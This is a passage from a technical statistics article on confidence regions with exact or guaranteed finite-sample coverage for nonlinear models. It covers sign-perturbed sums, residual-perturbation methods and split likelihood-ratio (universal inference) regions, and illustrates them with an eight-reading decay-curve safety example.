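| 2.7 | under 1% | under 1% |
| 6.0 | 38% | about 50% |
| 9.0 | 81% | over 99% |
| 14.2 | 98% | over 99% |

Both numbers of simulations give exactly 95% coverage, but 999 simulations give the region a much sharper edge. The unsafe pair that fits these data best has a statistic of 12.6, so with 999 simulations the region would very likely contain only safe pairs, and the verifier could then prove the requirement. With these data, the verifier cannot prove it using the other exact region, S(θ) ≤ 0.155. The weakness of the standard likelihood-ratio region is therefore its chi-square threshold, which simulation can replace, rather than its statistic.

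The engineer can draw the 19 sets of noise values once and add them to every candidate curve. This gives the region a definite boundary and leaves its coverage at 95%, because the region misses the true pair only when the test rejects that pair. But the 95% is an average over both the simulated and the real noise. If a company reused the same 19 sets for many data sets from one system, its long-run coverage would depend on that draw, and would be below 89% for about one such draw in ten. With 999 sets, the coverage would usually be within 1.4 percentage points of 95%.

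The test is harder when quantities other than the candidate are unknown. If σ is unknown, the likelihood-ratio statistic has a different distribution for each σ. Dufour calculates the p-value for every possible σ and rejects the pair only if the highest one is at most δ, so the coverage is at least 95%. But if the search doesn't find the highest p-value, the test may reject pairs that it should keep. Using an estimate of σ instead gives a parametric bootstrap test, which is valid only in the limit. A test-inversion interval for k alone that uses a fitted amplitude is also valid only in the limit.

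The ranking argument may also explain an unusually accurate bootstrap result. Davidson and MacKinnon cite a study by Davidson of a time series in which each value is ρ times the previous one plus noise. Inverting a bootstrap test gave intervals for ρ whose coverage was indistinguishable from nominal even with 100,000 simulations. The coverage of studentised intervals was much less accurate. If the noise is Gaussian and the series starts at zero, the scale of the noise does not affect the test statistic, so the statistic's distribution depends only on ρ. The test fixes ρ at the candidate value, which makes the bootstrap test an exact Monte Carlo test.

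To build the exact region for the decay curve from simulated noise, the engineer needs to know the noise distribution. If the real noise is distributed differently from the simulated noise, coverage can fall below 95%. If the engineer instead generates the comparison data by flipping the signs of the residuals at each candidate, a weaker assumption is enough, such as noise that is symmetric around zero.

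## Which regions have exact coverage because the noise is symmetric or exchangeable?

If the noise is independent and symmetric around zero, flipping the signs of some of its values does not change its distribution. If the noise is exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of its values is equally likely, shuffling the values does not change its distribution. The residuals at the true parameter are the noise, so flipping or shuffling them gives new noise with the same distribution, even if the engineer does not know it.

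### Hartley's region for Gaussian noise

The classical exact region makes the stronger assumption that the noise is Gaussian. Hartley published it in 1964. For each candidate θ, one chooses a p-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional data space and projects the residuals onto it. If P is the projection, the region keeps θ when

|P r(θ)|² / |(I − P) r(θ)|² ≤ pF/(n − p),

where F is the 1 − δ point of the F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom. At θ*, the two parts of the residual vector are independent and the unknown σ cancels from the ratio, so the coverage is exactly 1 − δ at every n. For the decay curve with eight readings and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 1.71.

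The subspace may depend on θ but not on the data. Its choice strongly affects the size of the region but not its coverage. For the decay curve, a subspace that captures the averages of the first four and last four readings would exclude curves that are too high or too low in either half. A subspace of patterns that alternate up and down would have the same coverage but exclude few wrong curves, because the difference between two decay curves contains little of such a pattern. Broemeling and Hartley (1968) returned to the question of which region is best in *Investigations of the optimality of a confidence region for the parameters*.

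Furlan and Mortarino, in *Comparison of exact and approximate simultaneous confidence regions in nonlinear regression models*, use the tangent plane at the candidate, which gives the lack-of-fit region with unknown σ. They applied it to models of how a technology spreads, checking about 12 million grid points for each of two data sets. In a three-parameter model of Algerian gas production, about 70% of the points in the exact region were also in the ellipsoid, compared with only 6% in a six-parameter model of the same data. The exact region's simulated coverage also fell as the noise grew, though less than the ellipsoid's. By Hartley's result, the exact region's coverage cannot fall when the noise is independent and Gaussian with constant variance, so the fall probably comes from the calculation.

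A symmetry of Gaussian noise connects Hartley's region to sign flips. If the noise values are independent with equal variance, rotating or reflecting the data space doesn't change their joint distribution. Rotating the residuals at random many times and calculating Hartley's ratio each time would reproduce the F threshold. Sign flips and shuffles are special cases of rotations and reflections, and they also preserve many non-Gaussian distributions.

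### Sign-dominant correlation regions

Campi and Weyer introduced a method based on signs for linear dynamical systems in 2005, building on work by Hartigan. Dalai, Weyer and Campi (2007), in *Parameter identification for nonlinear systems*, extended it to nonlinear systems without a measured input. The full name is "leave-out sign-dominant correlation regions", because the method leaves out candidates for which the estimated correlations nearly all have the same sign. For each candidate θ, it works as follows:

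1. Calculate the noise values w₁(θ), w₂(θ), … that the model would need to produce the data. At θ*, these are the true noise values.
2. Multiply neighbouring noise values, for example wₜ(θ)²wₜ₊₁(θ), with an odd power for at least one of them. At θ*, each product is as likely to be positive as negative.
3. Average the products over each of M subsets of the time points. One subset is empty and has average zero.
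4. Keep θ if at least q averages are positive and at least q are negative.

The subsets must form a group, meaning that for any two of them, the points in exactly one of the two make up another subset in the collection. At θ*, the number of positive averages is then equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to M − 1.

Two noise values, w₁ and w₂, show why. Their four subsets have the sums 0, w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂. With probability 1/4 both values are positive, which gives three positive sums, and with probability 1/4 both are negative, which gives none. Otherwise exactly one value is positive, and w₁ + w₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so there are two positive sums with probability 1/4 and one with probability 1/4.

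The method rejects θ* for the q lowest and the q highest counts, so its coverage is exactly 1 − 2q/M. Dalai and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations from

yₜ = θ(yₜ₋₁² − 1) + wₜ

with a true θ of zero. Using 256 subsets and q = 12, which gives a level of 90.6%, they obtained the interval −0.05 to 0.03. They then replaced wₜ²wₜ₊₁ by the simpler product wₜwₜ₊₁, whose mean in this system is zero for every θ. The coverage is still exact, but the interval no longer shrinks as the data accumulate. The user has to find an informative product by analysing the system, and Dalai and colleagues know of no general rule for doing so.

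A model with several parameters often needs several products, and the region is then the intersection of the regions for each product. With h products, the coverage is at least 1 − 2hq/M but no longer exact. The least-squares estimate can also fall outside the region.

### Sign-perturbed sums

In *Sign-Perturbed Sums* (2015), Csáji, Campi and Weyer removed both drawbacks for linear regression. Their method starts from the equation that defines the least-squares estimate, Σ xᵢrᵢ(θ) = 0, where xᵢ is the vector of known inputs for observation i. At the true parameter this sum is not zero, but it should look like the sums one gets after flipping the residuals' signs at random. The user chooses whole numbers q and m with q/m = δ, where m now counts the original data and m − 1 perturbed versions. For 95% coverage, they could be 5 and 100. For each candidate θ:

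1. Calculate the residuals r₁(θ), …, rₙ(θ).
2. Calculate T₀, the squared length of Σ xᵢrᵢ(θ), after rescaling the sum by the inputs' covariance. This is equivalent to projecting the residuals onto the space of possible predictions.
3. For each j from 1 to m − 1, multiply the residuals by random signs and calculate Tⱼ in the same way. The same m − 1 sign patterns serve for every candidate.
4. Reject θ if T₀ is among the q largest of the m values, with ties broken at random.

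If θ is far from the truth, the residuals contain a large systematic part that adds up in T₀ but partly cancels after random flips. T₀ is then usually the largest value, so the method rejects θ. At the least-squares estimate T₀ is zero, so the region contains the estimate except in rare cases where it is empty. Csáji and colleagues prove that the region contains the line segment from the estimate to any point in the region, so it is connected, although it need not be convex.

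In a two-parameter linear model with Gaussian noise, the average area of the sign-perturbed region was 20% larger than that of the exact F ellipsoid with 25 observations and 6% larger with 200. This increase is small given that the sign-perturbed region allows any independent, symmetric noise, not just Gaussian noise. The noise distribution may change from one observation to the next and need not have a finite variance.

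### Proof of exact coverage

Write each noise value as a sign sᵢ times a magnitude |εᵢ|, and treat the magnitudes as fixed. Since the noise is independent and symmetric, all 2ⁿ patterns of signs s = (s₁, …, sₙ) are equally likely. Perturbation j multiplies s by a random pattern αⱼ, which gives m patterns:

s, sα₁, sα₂, …, sαₘ₋₁.

These patterns are independent, even though they all contain s. For any fixed patterns c₀, …, cₘ₋₁, the probability that s = c₀ and sαⱼ = cⱼ for every j is

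P(s = c₀) · P(α₁ = c₀c₁) · … · P(αₘ₋₁ = c₀cₘ₋₁) = (1/2ⁿ)ᵐ,

which is the probability for m independent, equally likely patterns.

At θ*, the residuals equal the noise. The statistics T₀, …, Tₘ₋₁ therefore come from applying one function to m independent patterns with the same distribution. With ties broken at random, T₀ is equally likely to take any of the m ranks, so it is among the q largest with probability q/m. This holds for every set of magnitudes and therefore also on average over them:

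P_θ*(θ* ∈ Cₙ) = 1 − q/m.

The proof does not use linearity, and the function may depend on θ* in any way, as long as it is the same for all m patterns. The same argument works for exchangeable noise if one fixes the set of noise values instead of the magnitudes and uses random orderings instead of random signs.

### Flipping signs at the estimate

The wild bootstrap also flips the signs of residuals, but it uses the residuals at the estimate θ̂. Fitting has already removed part of the noise from these residuals, so the ranking argument does not apply.

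Two readings of an unknown constant show the difference. The estimate is their mean, which leaves residuals d and −d. Flipping each residual's sign at random and refitting gives a new estimate that is d lower, unchanged or d higher, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The 95% percentile interval runs from the smaller reading to the larger one, and for symmetric noise it contains the constant only half the time.

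Sign-perturbed sums with a large m return the same interval in about 10% of draws and the entire real line in the rest. The line always contains the true value and the interval contains it about half the time, so the exact 95% coverage is made up of roughly 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50%. Two readings do not provide enough information for a useful 95% interval under such weak assumptions, and the method usually returns the entire line rather than an interval that is too short.

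Csáji and colleagues point out that bootstrap methods apply more widely because they do not require symmetric noise and some can handle correlated noise. However, in *Comparison among simultaneous confidence regions for nonlinear diffusion models*, Furlan and Mortarino (2020) found that bootstrap regions reproduced the curved shape of the exact region but did not extend to its boundary and had coverage below the nominal level.

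### Two methods for separable nonlinear models

In October 2026, Szentpéteri and colleagues applied these ideas to separable models such as the decay curve. They proposed two algorithms. Both start by calculating the residuals at the candidate and perturbing them m − 1 times with random sign flips or permutations.

The residual-perturbed gradient method replaces the inputs in sign-perturbed sums by the model's derivatives at the candidate. If P(θ) projects onto the tangent plane at θ and Gⱼ is perturbation j, the statistic is

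Tⱼ = |P(θ)Gⱼr(θ)|², with G₀ leaving the residuals unchanged.

The lack-of-fit region also uses the statistic T₀, but here the threshold comes from the perturbed residuals instead of a chi-square or F distribution.

The global-fit-gap method adds each set of perturbed residuals to the candidate curve to make an artificial data set, then refits the model to it. Its statistic is the candidate's sum of squares on that data set minus the lowest sum of squares over all parameter values. For the real data this is S(θ) − S(θ̂), as in the likelihood-ratio region. The method resembles the Monte Carlo test of the previous section but uses perturbed residuals in place of simulated noise.

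Both methods reject θ if the statistic for the real data is among the q largest, so by the ranking argument both have coverage exactly 1 − q/m. The residual-perturbed gradient also requires the derivatives to be linearly independent, which they are for the decay curve whenever A > 0.

Szentpéteri and colleagues checked the coverage on a system with three unknown parameters and 250 observations. The noise values were drawn independently from a Pareto distribution with shape parameter 1.5, which has infinite variance. The usual central limit theorem does not apply to such noise, so the standard ellipsoid has no guarantee even as n goes to infinity. Permutations were valid because the noise values were independent and identically distributed, but sign flips would be invalid because Pareto noise is never negative. The table shows the observed coverage in 10,000 trials with q = 1.

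| m | Nominal coverage | Residual-perturbed gradient | Global fit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 80% | 79.9% | 79.7% |
| 10 | 90% | 89.9% | 89.6% |
| 20 | 95% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 50 | 98% | 97.9% | 98.2% |

All differences from the nominal values are within simulation error. The simulation used only one set of true parameters, but the proof holds for every set, so the simulation mainly checks the implementation.

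### One candidate for the decay curve

The earlier data set, whose readings lie exactly on the true curve, is unsuitable here. These methods learn the size of the noise from the residuals, and with no noise the region around the best fit would shrink almost to a point. Suppose instead that the engineer's eight readings are

0.84, 0.73, 0.33, 0.38, 0.18, 0.27, 0.14, 0.18.

The candidate is the unsafe pair A = 0.7, k = 0.2. Subtracting its curve from the readings leaves the residuals

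0.21, 0.16, −0.19, −0.09, −0.24, −0.11, −0.21, −0.13.

The first two residuals are positive and the other six are negative, which suggests that the candidate decays too slowly. The tangent plane at the candidate contains all linear combinations of exp(−0.2t) and t·exp(−0.2t). Projecting the residuals onto this plane gives T₀ = 0.178, while their total squared length is 0.245.

Next, the engineer flips signs at random. One possible draw is −, +, +, −, +, −, −, +, which changes the residuals to

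−0.21, 0.16, −0.19, 0.09, −0.24, 0.11, 0.21, −0.13.

This sequence jumps up and down, and no combination of the two smooth functions comes close to it. The projection gives T = 0.019.

With eight readings there are only 256 sign patterns, so we can calculate the statistic for all of them. Its average is 0.064. Six patterns give a larger value than T₀, the value for the original residuals. Three of these flip the third residual, the third and fourth, and the first two, respectively, and the other three are the same patterns with all signs reversed. The all-plus and all-minus patterns give exactly T₀, and the other 248 give less.

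With m = 1,000 and q = 50, about 27 of the 999 perturbed statistics exceed T₀. The method keeps a pair only if at least 50 do, so it almost always rejects this unsafe one. With m = 20 and q = 1, it keeps the pair if at least one of the 19 perturbed statistics exceeds T₀, so it rejects the pair in only about 59% of draws. The coverage is 95% in both cases.

### False stationary points and repeated refits

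The residual-perturbed gradient region shares a weakness with the lack-of-fit region. It almost always contains the stationary points of S, however badly the curve fits there, because T₀ is zero wherever the derivative of S is zero.

Szentpéteri and colleagues demonstrated this with a wave-like curve, γ sin(βx)/(βx), and 72 noisy observations. The residual-perturbed gradient gave a region around the best fit and a separate one around stationary points with a worse fit. The global fit gap gave only the region around the best fit.

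In the decay model, the problem arises when the decay rate k is very large. If A is fixed, the curve then falls almost to zero before the first reading, and S hardly changes as k increases further. At these rates, the tangent plane nearly coincides with the plane of the first two readings. Flipping signs does not change the squared length of the first two residuals, so T₀ and all the perturbed statistics are almost equal, and their ranking depends on tiny remaining terms.

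Expanding these terms for large k shows that if the first four readings are positive, at least one sign pattern in eight gives a larger statistic than the original. One in eight is more than 5%, so with a large m the 95% region contains arbitrarily fast decay rates. For the readings above, the region includes curves whose sum of squares is about 1.65, compared with about 0.05 for the true curve.

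Dufour's theorem implies that every valid region for k is unbounded for some data sets, but this region is unbounded even when the signal is strong. The fast curves satisfy the requirement that the quantity be at most 0.2 at time 6, so they do not prevent a proof of that requirement, though they would prevent a proof that the quantity stays above some minimum.

The global fit gap excludes these curves. At very large k the candidate curve is almost zero, so the perturbed data sets are the readings with some signs flipped. All eight readings are positive, and so is every decay curve with A > 0, so flipping a reading's sign moves it farther from every possible curve and makes the best fit worse. The original data therefore have the largest gap between the candidate and the best fit, and only the pattern with all plus signs can tie with them.

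This method requires a new nonlinear fit for every perturbation at every candidate. On a grid of 400 pairs with m = 1,000, the engineer would need about 400,000 fits, each of which can stop at a local minimum. The residual-perturbed gradient needs only one matrix of derivatives for each candidate, followed by simple multiplications.

### Limits of the guarantee

The perturbations are random, so two engineers with the same data can obtain different regions, especially when m is small. In the two-parameter linear model with 25 observations, the average area of the sign-perturbed region was 34% larger with m = 20 than with m = 600. Csáji and colleagues found little benefit in raising m above 200.

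With very few observations, the random draw of sign patterns can make the region the entire parameter space. For the decay curve with m = 20, one of the 19 patterns may be all plus or all minus. Under the residual-perturbed gradient, that pattern's statistic equals T₀ at every candidate, and if it also wins the random tie-break, the method rejects nothing. With eight readings, this happens in about 7% of draws.

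Since q is at least 1, m must be at least 1/δ, so a failure probability of one in a million requires at least a million statistics for each candidate. The number of observations also sets a limit, because eight readings allow only 256 sign patterns. For the decay curve with δ = 0.001 and a large m, the residual-perturbed gradient would return the entire parameter space in about 87% of draws.

Exact coverage is guaranteed only if the assumptions about the noise hold. Csáji and colleagues tested sign-perturbed sums on noise in which each value had a correlation of 0.3 with the previous one. With 200 observations, the nominal 95% region had 88.8% coverage, about the same as the standard ellipsoid's 88.3%. Flipping signs in blocks of ten consecutive residuals raised the coverage to 94.4%, but the guarantee is then only approximate. A constant sensor offset means the noise is not symmetric about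 zero, although it can still be exchangeable. If noise levels differ between observations, permutations are invalid, but sign flips can still be valid.

The model must also be well-specified, because otherwise no candidate has residuals equal to the noise. In one experiment, Csáji and colleagues fitted a two-parameter model to a system with three parameters. The region contained the best-fitting pair in 95.1% of a million simulations, but no theorem guarantees this coverage.

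Guille-Escuret and Ndiaye (2024), in *Finite Sample Confidence Regions for Linear Regression Parameters Using Arbitrary Predictors*, weaken the symmetry assumption for linear models. They require only independent noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its distribution can be skewed. Their method predicts some of the observations from the others and forms the interval between each observation and its prediction. Each interval contains the true noise-free value with probability at least 1/2, so it is unlikely that very few of them do. The region keeps every θ whose model outputs fall inside enough of the intervals.

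This counting argument also works for nonlinear models, but eight readings are too few for it to be useful. If the engineer fits a curve to three readings and tests the other five, at least one of the five intervals contains the true value with probability 96.9%, and at least two do with probability 81.3%. A 95% region therefore has to keep every curve that passes through at least one interval.

All the perturbation methods can test whether a single candidate, such as A = 0.7, k = 0.2, belongs to the region, but they do not give a formula for the region that a verifier could use. Testing a grid of candidates leaves gaps between the points, so a rigorous proof needs an outer enclosure, a set that contains the whole region. For linear models, Csáji and colleagues calculate an ellipsoid that contains the sign-perturbed region. *Distribution-Free Confidence Ellipsoids for Ridge Regression with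 PAC Bounds* (2026) generalises this construction to ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large parameters.

### Feedback and state-dependent data

The methods for regression assume that the inputs are fixed in advance or independent of the noise. The decay curve satisfies this, because the engineer chooses the measurement times beforehand. Many control systems do not. For example, in the model

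yₜ = a·yₜ₋₁ + b·uₜ₋₁ + wₜ,

where uₜ is the control input, each output depends on the previous one and therefore on earlier noise. If the engineer flips the sign of w₃ but keeps the recorded outputs, the new data are inconsistent, since y₃ and all later outputs would have been different. The original and perturbed statistics then have different distributions, and the ranking argument fails.

Carè, Weyer and colleagues (2024), in *Signed-Perturbed Sums Estimation of ARX Systems*, solve this by rebuilding the history for each sign pattern. At a candidate (a, b), they calculate the noise from the data, flip its signs according to the pattern, and run the model forward from the same starting values with the same control inputs. They calculate the perturbed statistic with the regenerated outputs in place of the recorded ones. At the true parameters, the original and perturbed histories have the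 same distribution, so the coverage is again exactly 1 − q/m.

The noise values need not be independent, as long as flipping any combination of their signs leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The size of one noise value may therefore depend on the sizes of earlier ones. As n grows, the region eventually excludes every wrong parameter and fits inside an ellipsoid only slightly larger than the standard asymptotic one.

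Their theorem assumes that the control inputs do not react to the noise. This assumption fails in a feedback loop, because the controller chooses each input after observing the outputs. *Sign-Perturbed Sums (SPS) with Instrumental Variables for the Identification of ARX Systems* (Volpe, Csáji and colleagues, 2015) handles this case with instruments. A typical instrument is an external reference signal, which influences the inputs and outputs but is independent of the noise. The instruments replace the past outputs and inputs as weights in the sums, so the engineer can flip signs without rebuilding that history, and the coverage is still exact. *Non-Asymptotic State-Space Identification of Closed-Loop Stochastic Linear Systems using Instrumental Variables* (2023) applies instruments to feedback systems in state-space form, which describes a system through internal variables.

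For nonlinear systems whose next output depends on earlier ones, the method of Dalai and colleagues works if the engineer can recover the noise from the outputs. In the model yₜ = θyₜ₋₁ + yₜ₋₁wₜ, for example, the prediction errors yₜ₋₁wₜ are not independent, but dividing each one by yₜ₋₁ recovers the noise wₜ if yₜ₋₁ is not zero.

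## Can splitting the data make a likelihood-ratio region valid at every sample size?

Splitting the data makes the region valid at every sample size if the engineer knows the likelihood. The ordinary likelihood-ratio region compares each candidate with the best fit to the same data. The distribution of this ratio depends on the model, so the threshold must come from Wilks' theorem or simulation. In *Universal Inference*, Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2020) instead estimate the parameters from one part of the data and use the other part to compare each candidate's likelihood with the estimate's. The threshold is then 1/δ for every model and sample size.

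### The split likelihood-ratio region

The method has four steps:

1. Divide the observations into two groups, D₀ and D₁, without looking at their values.
2. Calculate an estimate θ̂₁ from D₁ alone.
3. For each candidate θ, calculate T(θ) = L₀(θ̂₁)/L₀(θ), where L₀ is the likelihood of the data in D₀.
4. Keep θ if T(θ) ≤ 1/δ.

For Gaussian noise with known σ, taking logarithms turns the last step into

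S₀(θ) − S₀(θ̂₁) ≤ 2σ² log(1/δ),

where S₀ is the sum of squares over D₀. With δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 5.99σ². For a model with two parameters this equals the threshold of the ordinary likelihood-ratio region, because a chi-square variable with two degrees of freedom exceeds x with probability exp(−x/2). The regions still differ, since S₀ covers only part of the data and θ̂₁ does not minimise it.

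### Proof of coverage

Suppose first that the data in D₁ are fixed, so that θ̂₁ is a constant ψ. Let p_θ(y) be the density of the data in D₀ under θ. At the true parameter θ*, the expected ratio is

E[L₀(ψ)/L₀(θ*)] = ∫ [p_ψ(y)/p_θ*(y)] p_θ*(y) dy = ∫ p_ψ(y) dy ≤ 1.

The integral runs over the data sets that are possible under θ*, so it can be less than 1 if ψ gives some probability to data that θ* rules out. The bound holds for every D₁, so it also holds on average over D₁, which gives E[T(θ*)] ≤ 1.

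Markov's inequality completes the proof. If a non-negative quantity has mean at most 1, it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, because otherwise those large values alone would push the mean above 1. The region misses θ* only when T(θ*) > 1/δ, so

P_θ*(θ* ∈ Cₙ) ≥ 1 − δ for every n and every θ*.

The proof uses only the independence of D₀ from D₁ and the fact that a density integrates to 1, so it needs none of the regularity conditions behind the chi-square threshold. It therefore applies to the decay curve even at amplitudes near zero, where the ellipsoid's coverage drops sharply. The region can be unbounded at those amplitudes, as Dufour's theorem requires.

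The estimate θ̂₁ does not have to be the best fit either. If the fitting software stops at a local minimum, the region usually becomes larger, but its guarantee still holds.

### Eight readings in two halves

Suppose the engineer splits the eight readings from the sign-flipping example and fits the curve to the first, third, fifth and seventh. The estimate is A = 1.23, k = 0.79, which gives a curve that decays too fast. Its sum of squares on the other four readings is 0.086, so the region contains every pair with S₀(θ) ≤ 0.086 + 0.060 = 0.146. This includes the unsafe pair A = 0.7, k = 0.2, which fits these four readings better than the estimate does, with a sum of squares of only 0.064.

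Swapping the two halves reverses the result. The estimate is now A = 1.19, k = 0.51, and the unsafe pair has a ratio T of about 140, above the limit of 20. Every other unsafe pair has a ratio above 70, so a verifier could prove the safety requirement from this region.

Wasserman and colleagues suggest averaging the two ratios, which they call cross-fitting. Each ratio has an expected value of at most 1 at the true parameter, so their average does too, even though the ratios depend on each other. For these readings, the average exceeds 35 at every unsafe pair, so the cross-fit region excludes all of them and the safety proof succeeds.

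The earlier region S(θ) ≤ 0.155 also excludes every unsafe pair here, and its coverage is exactly 95%. With known Gaussian noise and eight readings, the engineer gains little from splitting. Splitting is more useful when no exact threshold is available and the noise distribution is unusual or the observations depend on each other.

### The price of splitting

The increase in the region's size from splitting the data is easiest to calculate for a Gaussian mean. Suppose we observe n independent vectors in d dimensions, each equal to an unknown mean θ plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The classical region is a ball around the sample mean with squared radius χ²/n, where χ² is the 1 − δ quantile of the chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom.

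Now split the data evenly, and let Ȳ₀ and Ȳ₁ be the means of the two halves. The condition T(θ) ≤ 1/δ becomes

(n/4)|θ − Ȳ₀|² − (n/4)|Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀|² ≤ log(1/δ),

which is a ball around Ȳ₀ with squared radius (4/n) log(1/δ) + |Ȳ₀ − Ȳ₁|². Each half-sample mean has variance 2/n in every coordinate, so the last term has expected value 4d/n. The expected squared radius is therefore

(4 log(1/δ) + 4d)/n.

With d = 2 and δ = 0.05, the expected squared radius is 20.0/n, which is 3.3 times the classical region's 5.99/n. *Gaussian universal likelihood ratio testing* (Dunn, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) obtains the same formula. The two regions' thresholds are equal for d = 2, so the whole increase comes from splitting. Using half the data for the likelihood raises 5.99/n to 12.0/n, and the squared distance between the two half-sample means adds 8/n on average. The region's average area grows by the same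 factor of 3.3.

The engineer can reduce this cost by changing the proportions of the split. Dunn and colleagues derive the share of the data that should go into the likelihood to minimise the expected squared radius. At d = 2 and δ = 0.05 it is two thirds, which lowers the ratio to 3.0. They obtain a larger improvement by splitting the data at random many times and averaging the ratios, which also removes the dependence on a single split. Their formulas give the following squared radii at δ = 0.05, as multiples of the classical one:

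| Dimensions | One even split | One split in the best proportion | Average over many even splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

The last column relies on a large-sample approximation for the region's size, but the coverage guarantee does not.

The best proportion is different for hypotheses that fix only some of the parameters. Strieder and Drton (2022), in *On the choice of the splitting ratio*, find that an even split works well for testing these hypotheses in low dimensions. In higher dimensions, they recommend using more than half of the data for the estimate and the rest for the likelihood.

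The engineer must choose the split, or the number of splits to average, before seeing the results. Trying several splits and reporting the smallest region would invalidate the guarantee.

### Coverage far above the nominal level

Markov's inequality is a crude bound, and for Gaussian noise we can calculate how crude. Let Δ be the vector of differences between the predictions of θ̂₁ and θ* at the points in D₀, and let R = |Δ|/σ. Given D₁,

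log T(θ*) = RZ − R²/2,

where Z is a standard normal variable. The region misses θ* when Z > log(1/δ)/R + R/2. The right-hand side is never below √(2 log(1/δ)), which is 2.45 for δ = 0.05, so the probability of a miss is at most 0.72%. The nominal 95% region therefore has at least 99.28% coverage at every n, for any regression curve with known Gaussian noise. In a linear model with two parameters and two equally informative halves, the coverage is about 99.8%.

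*On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference* gives the same lower limit on coverage, 99.28%, for large samples from any correctly specified model that satisfies the usual regularity conditions. Coverage approaches 100% if the estimate converges more slowly than 1/√n, as often happens in models with very many parameters.

If the noise is known to be Gaussian, lowering the threshold from 5.99σ² to 2.71σ² still guarantees 95% coverage, because √2.71 is the 95% point of the standard normal distribution. For a two-dimensional mean, the lower threshold reduces the ratio of squared radii from 3.3 to 2.2.

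A threshold that varies with the candidate gives exact coverage. Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models*, point out that such thresholds exist but can be cumbersome, since they depend on both the candidate and the estimate. For Gaussian noise the rule is simple. Let r₀(θ) be the candidate's residuals on D₀ and Δ(θ) the difference between the estimate's predictions and its own. Keep θ if

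r₀(θ)·Δ(θ) ≤ 1.645 σ|Δ(θ)|.

At the true parameter, the left-hand side divided by σ|Δ(θ)| is a standard normal variable. In the first split of the eight readings, this ratio is 1.91 for the unsafe pair, so the exact rule rejects the pair, which the universal threshold kept.

For other models, *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference* proposes dividing the statistic by an estimated standard deviation and correcting for bias. Coverage then tends to exactly 95% as the sample grows, but it is no longer guaranteed at finite sample sizes.

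### A random threshold

A refinement by Ramdas and Manole keeps the guarantee and uses up most of the excess coverage. The engineer draws one number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and rejects θ if T(θ) > U/δ. The region is never larger than before, and the proof changes by one line:

P(T(θ*) > U/δ) = P(U < δT(θ*)) ≤ δE[T(θ*)] ≤ δ.

In *Universal inference for variance components*, Zhang, Ekvall and Molstad (2025) use this version to estimate how much of a trait's variation comes from different sources, such as genes and environment. Standard intervals for one source can lose coverage when another source contributes almost nothing or almost everything, but the split intervals keep their coverage. Because the observations are correlated, Zhang and colleagues replace L₀ with the likelihood of D₀ given D₁.

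For Gaussian noise, randomisation lowers the threshold from 5.99σ² to 3.99σ² on average. In the two-parameter linear model with equally informative halves, coverage falls from about 99.8% to just above 95%. The disadvantage is that the region also depends on the random draw of U. If U is below 0.05, the region excludes even the estimate θ̂₁, whose ratio is 1. The region is no longer valid if an engineer draws U again after an inconvenient result.

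### Unknown noise variance and other nuisance parameters

To obtain a region for only some of the parameters, Wasserman and colleagues replace L₀(θ) with its maximum over the others. For the decay rate alone, the ratio becomes L₀(θ̂₁) divided by the highest likelihood that any amplitude achieves at that rate. The resulting region includes a rate if at least one pair with that rate is in the joint region, so the coverage guarantee still holds. The threshold stays at 5.99σ², whereas the ordinary profile likelihood uses 3.84σ² for a single parameter. *PHYSTAT Informal Review* (Cousins and Wasserman, 2024), a guide for particle physicists, combines this maximisation with averaging over many splits.

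When the method involves maximisation, the result again depends on the quality of the software. If the search doesn't find the highest likelihood, the ratio is too large and the method may reject a value it should keep. Using an upper bound on the maximum likelihood avoids this problem, because it can only make the ratio smaller.

When σ is unknown, the engineer estimates it from D₁ for the numerator and maximises over it in the denominator. With n₀ observations in D₀, the region consists of every θ with

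log[S₀(θ)/(n₀σ̂₁²)] ≤ (2/n₀) log(1/δ) + S₀(θ̂₁)/(n₀σ̂₁²) − 1.

Eight readings are too few for this. In the first split, the residuals give σ̂₁ = 0.056, little more than half the true value. The region then allows S₀(θ) up to about 20, but even a flat line at zero has a sum of squares of only 0.78, so every decay rate remains possible. Exchanging the halves does not help.

### Averaging over a prior instead of splitting

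Wasserman and colleagues mention a version that uses all the data at once. It replaces L₀(θ̂₁) with the average of the full likelihood over a prior distribution, and keeps θ if this average is at most 1/δ times the full likelihood at θ. The expected ratio at the true parameter is again at most 1, even if the prior is unrealistic, provided the engineer chose the prior before seeing the data.

For the decay curve this needs only a two-dimensional integral, but in models with many parameters the integral is often impractical. If the readings lie exactly on the true curve and the prior is uniform for A and k between 0 and 2, the region is roughly S(θ) − S(θ̂) ≤ 15σ², with a threshold about 2.5 times the ordinary one. This enlarges the region less than a single even split does, but the region still contains the unsafe pair, whose statistic is 14.2.

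### Time series and data-dependent stopping

The sequential version makes a new estimate before each observation. Consider a system whose next output depends on the previous one and on a control input u:

yₜ = f(yₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁, θ) + εₜ.

Let θ̂ₜ₋₁ be an estimate from the data up to time t − 1. The running ratio is

Rₜ(θ) = ∏ p(yᵢ | past, θ̂ᵢ₋₁) / p(yᵢ | past, θ), for i = 1, …, t,

and the region at time t contains every θ with Rₜ(θ) ≤ 1/δ. For Gaussian noise this means

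Σ [rᵢ(θ)² − eᵢ²] ≤ 2σ² log(1/δ),

where rᵢ(θ) is the candidate's residual and eᵢ is the error of the prediction made with θ̂ᵢ₋₁, before yᵢ was known.

At the true parameter, the integral from the coverage proof shows that each new factor has an expected value of at most 1, given the past. The ratio behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays games that are fair or unfavourable. Ville's inequality states that such a gambler's wealth ever exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Therefore

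P_θ*(θ* ∈ Cₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

Statisticians call such a series of regions a confidence sequence. The engineer may look at the region after every observation and stop whenever it is small enough, for instance when a safety proof succeeds. The intersection of the current region with all earlier ones is also valid.

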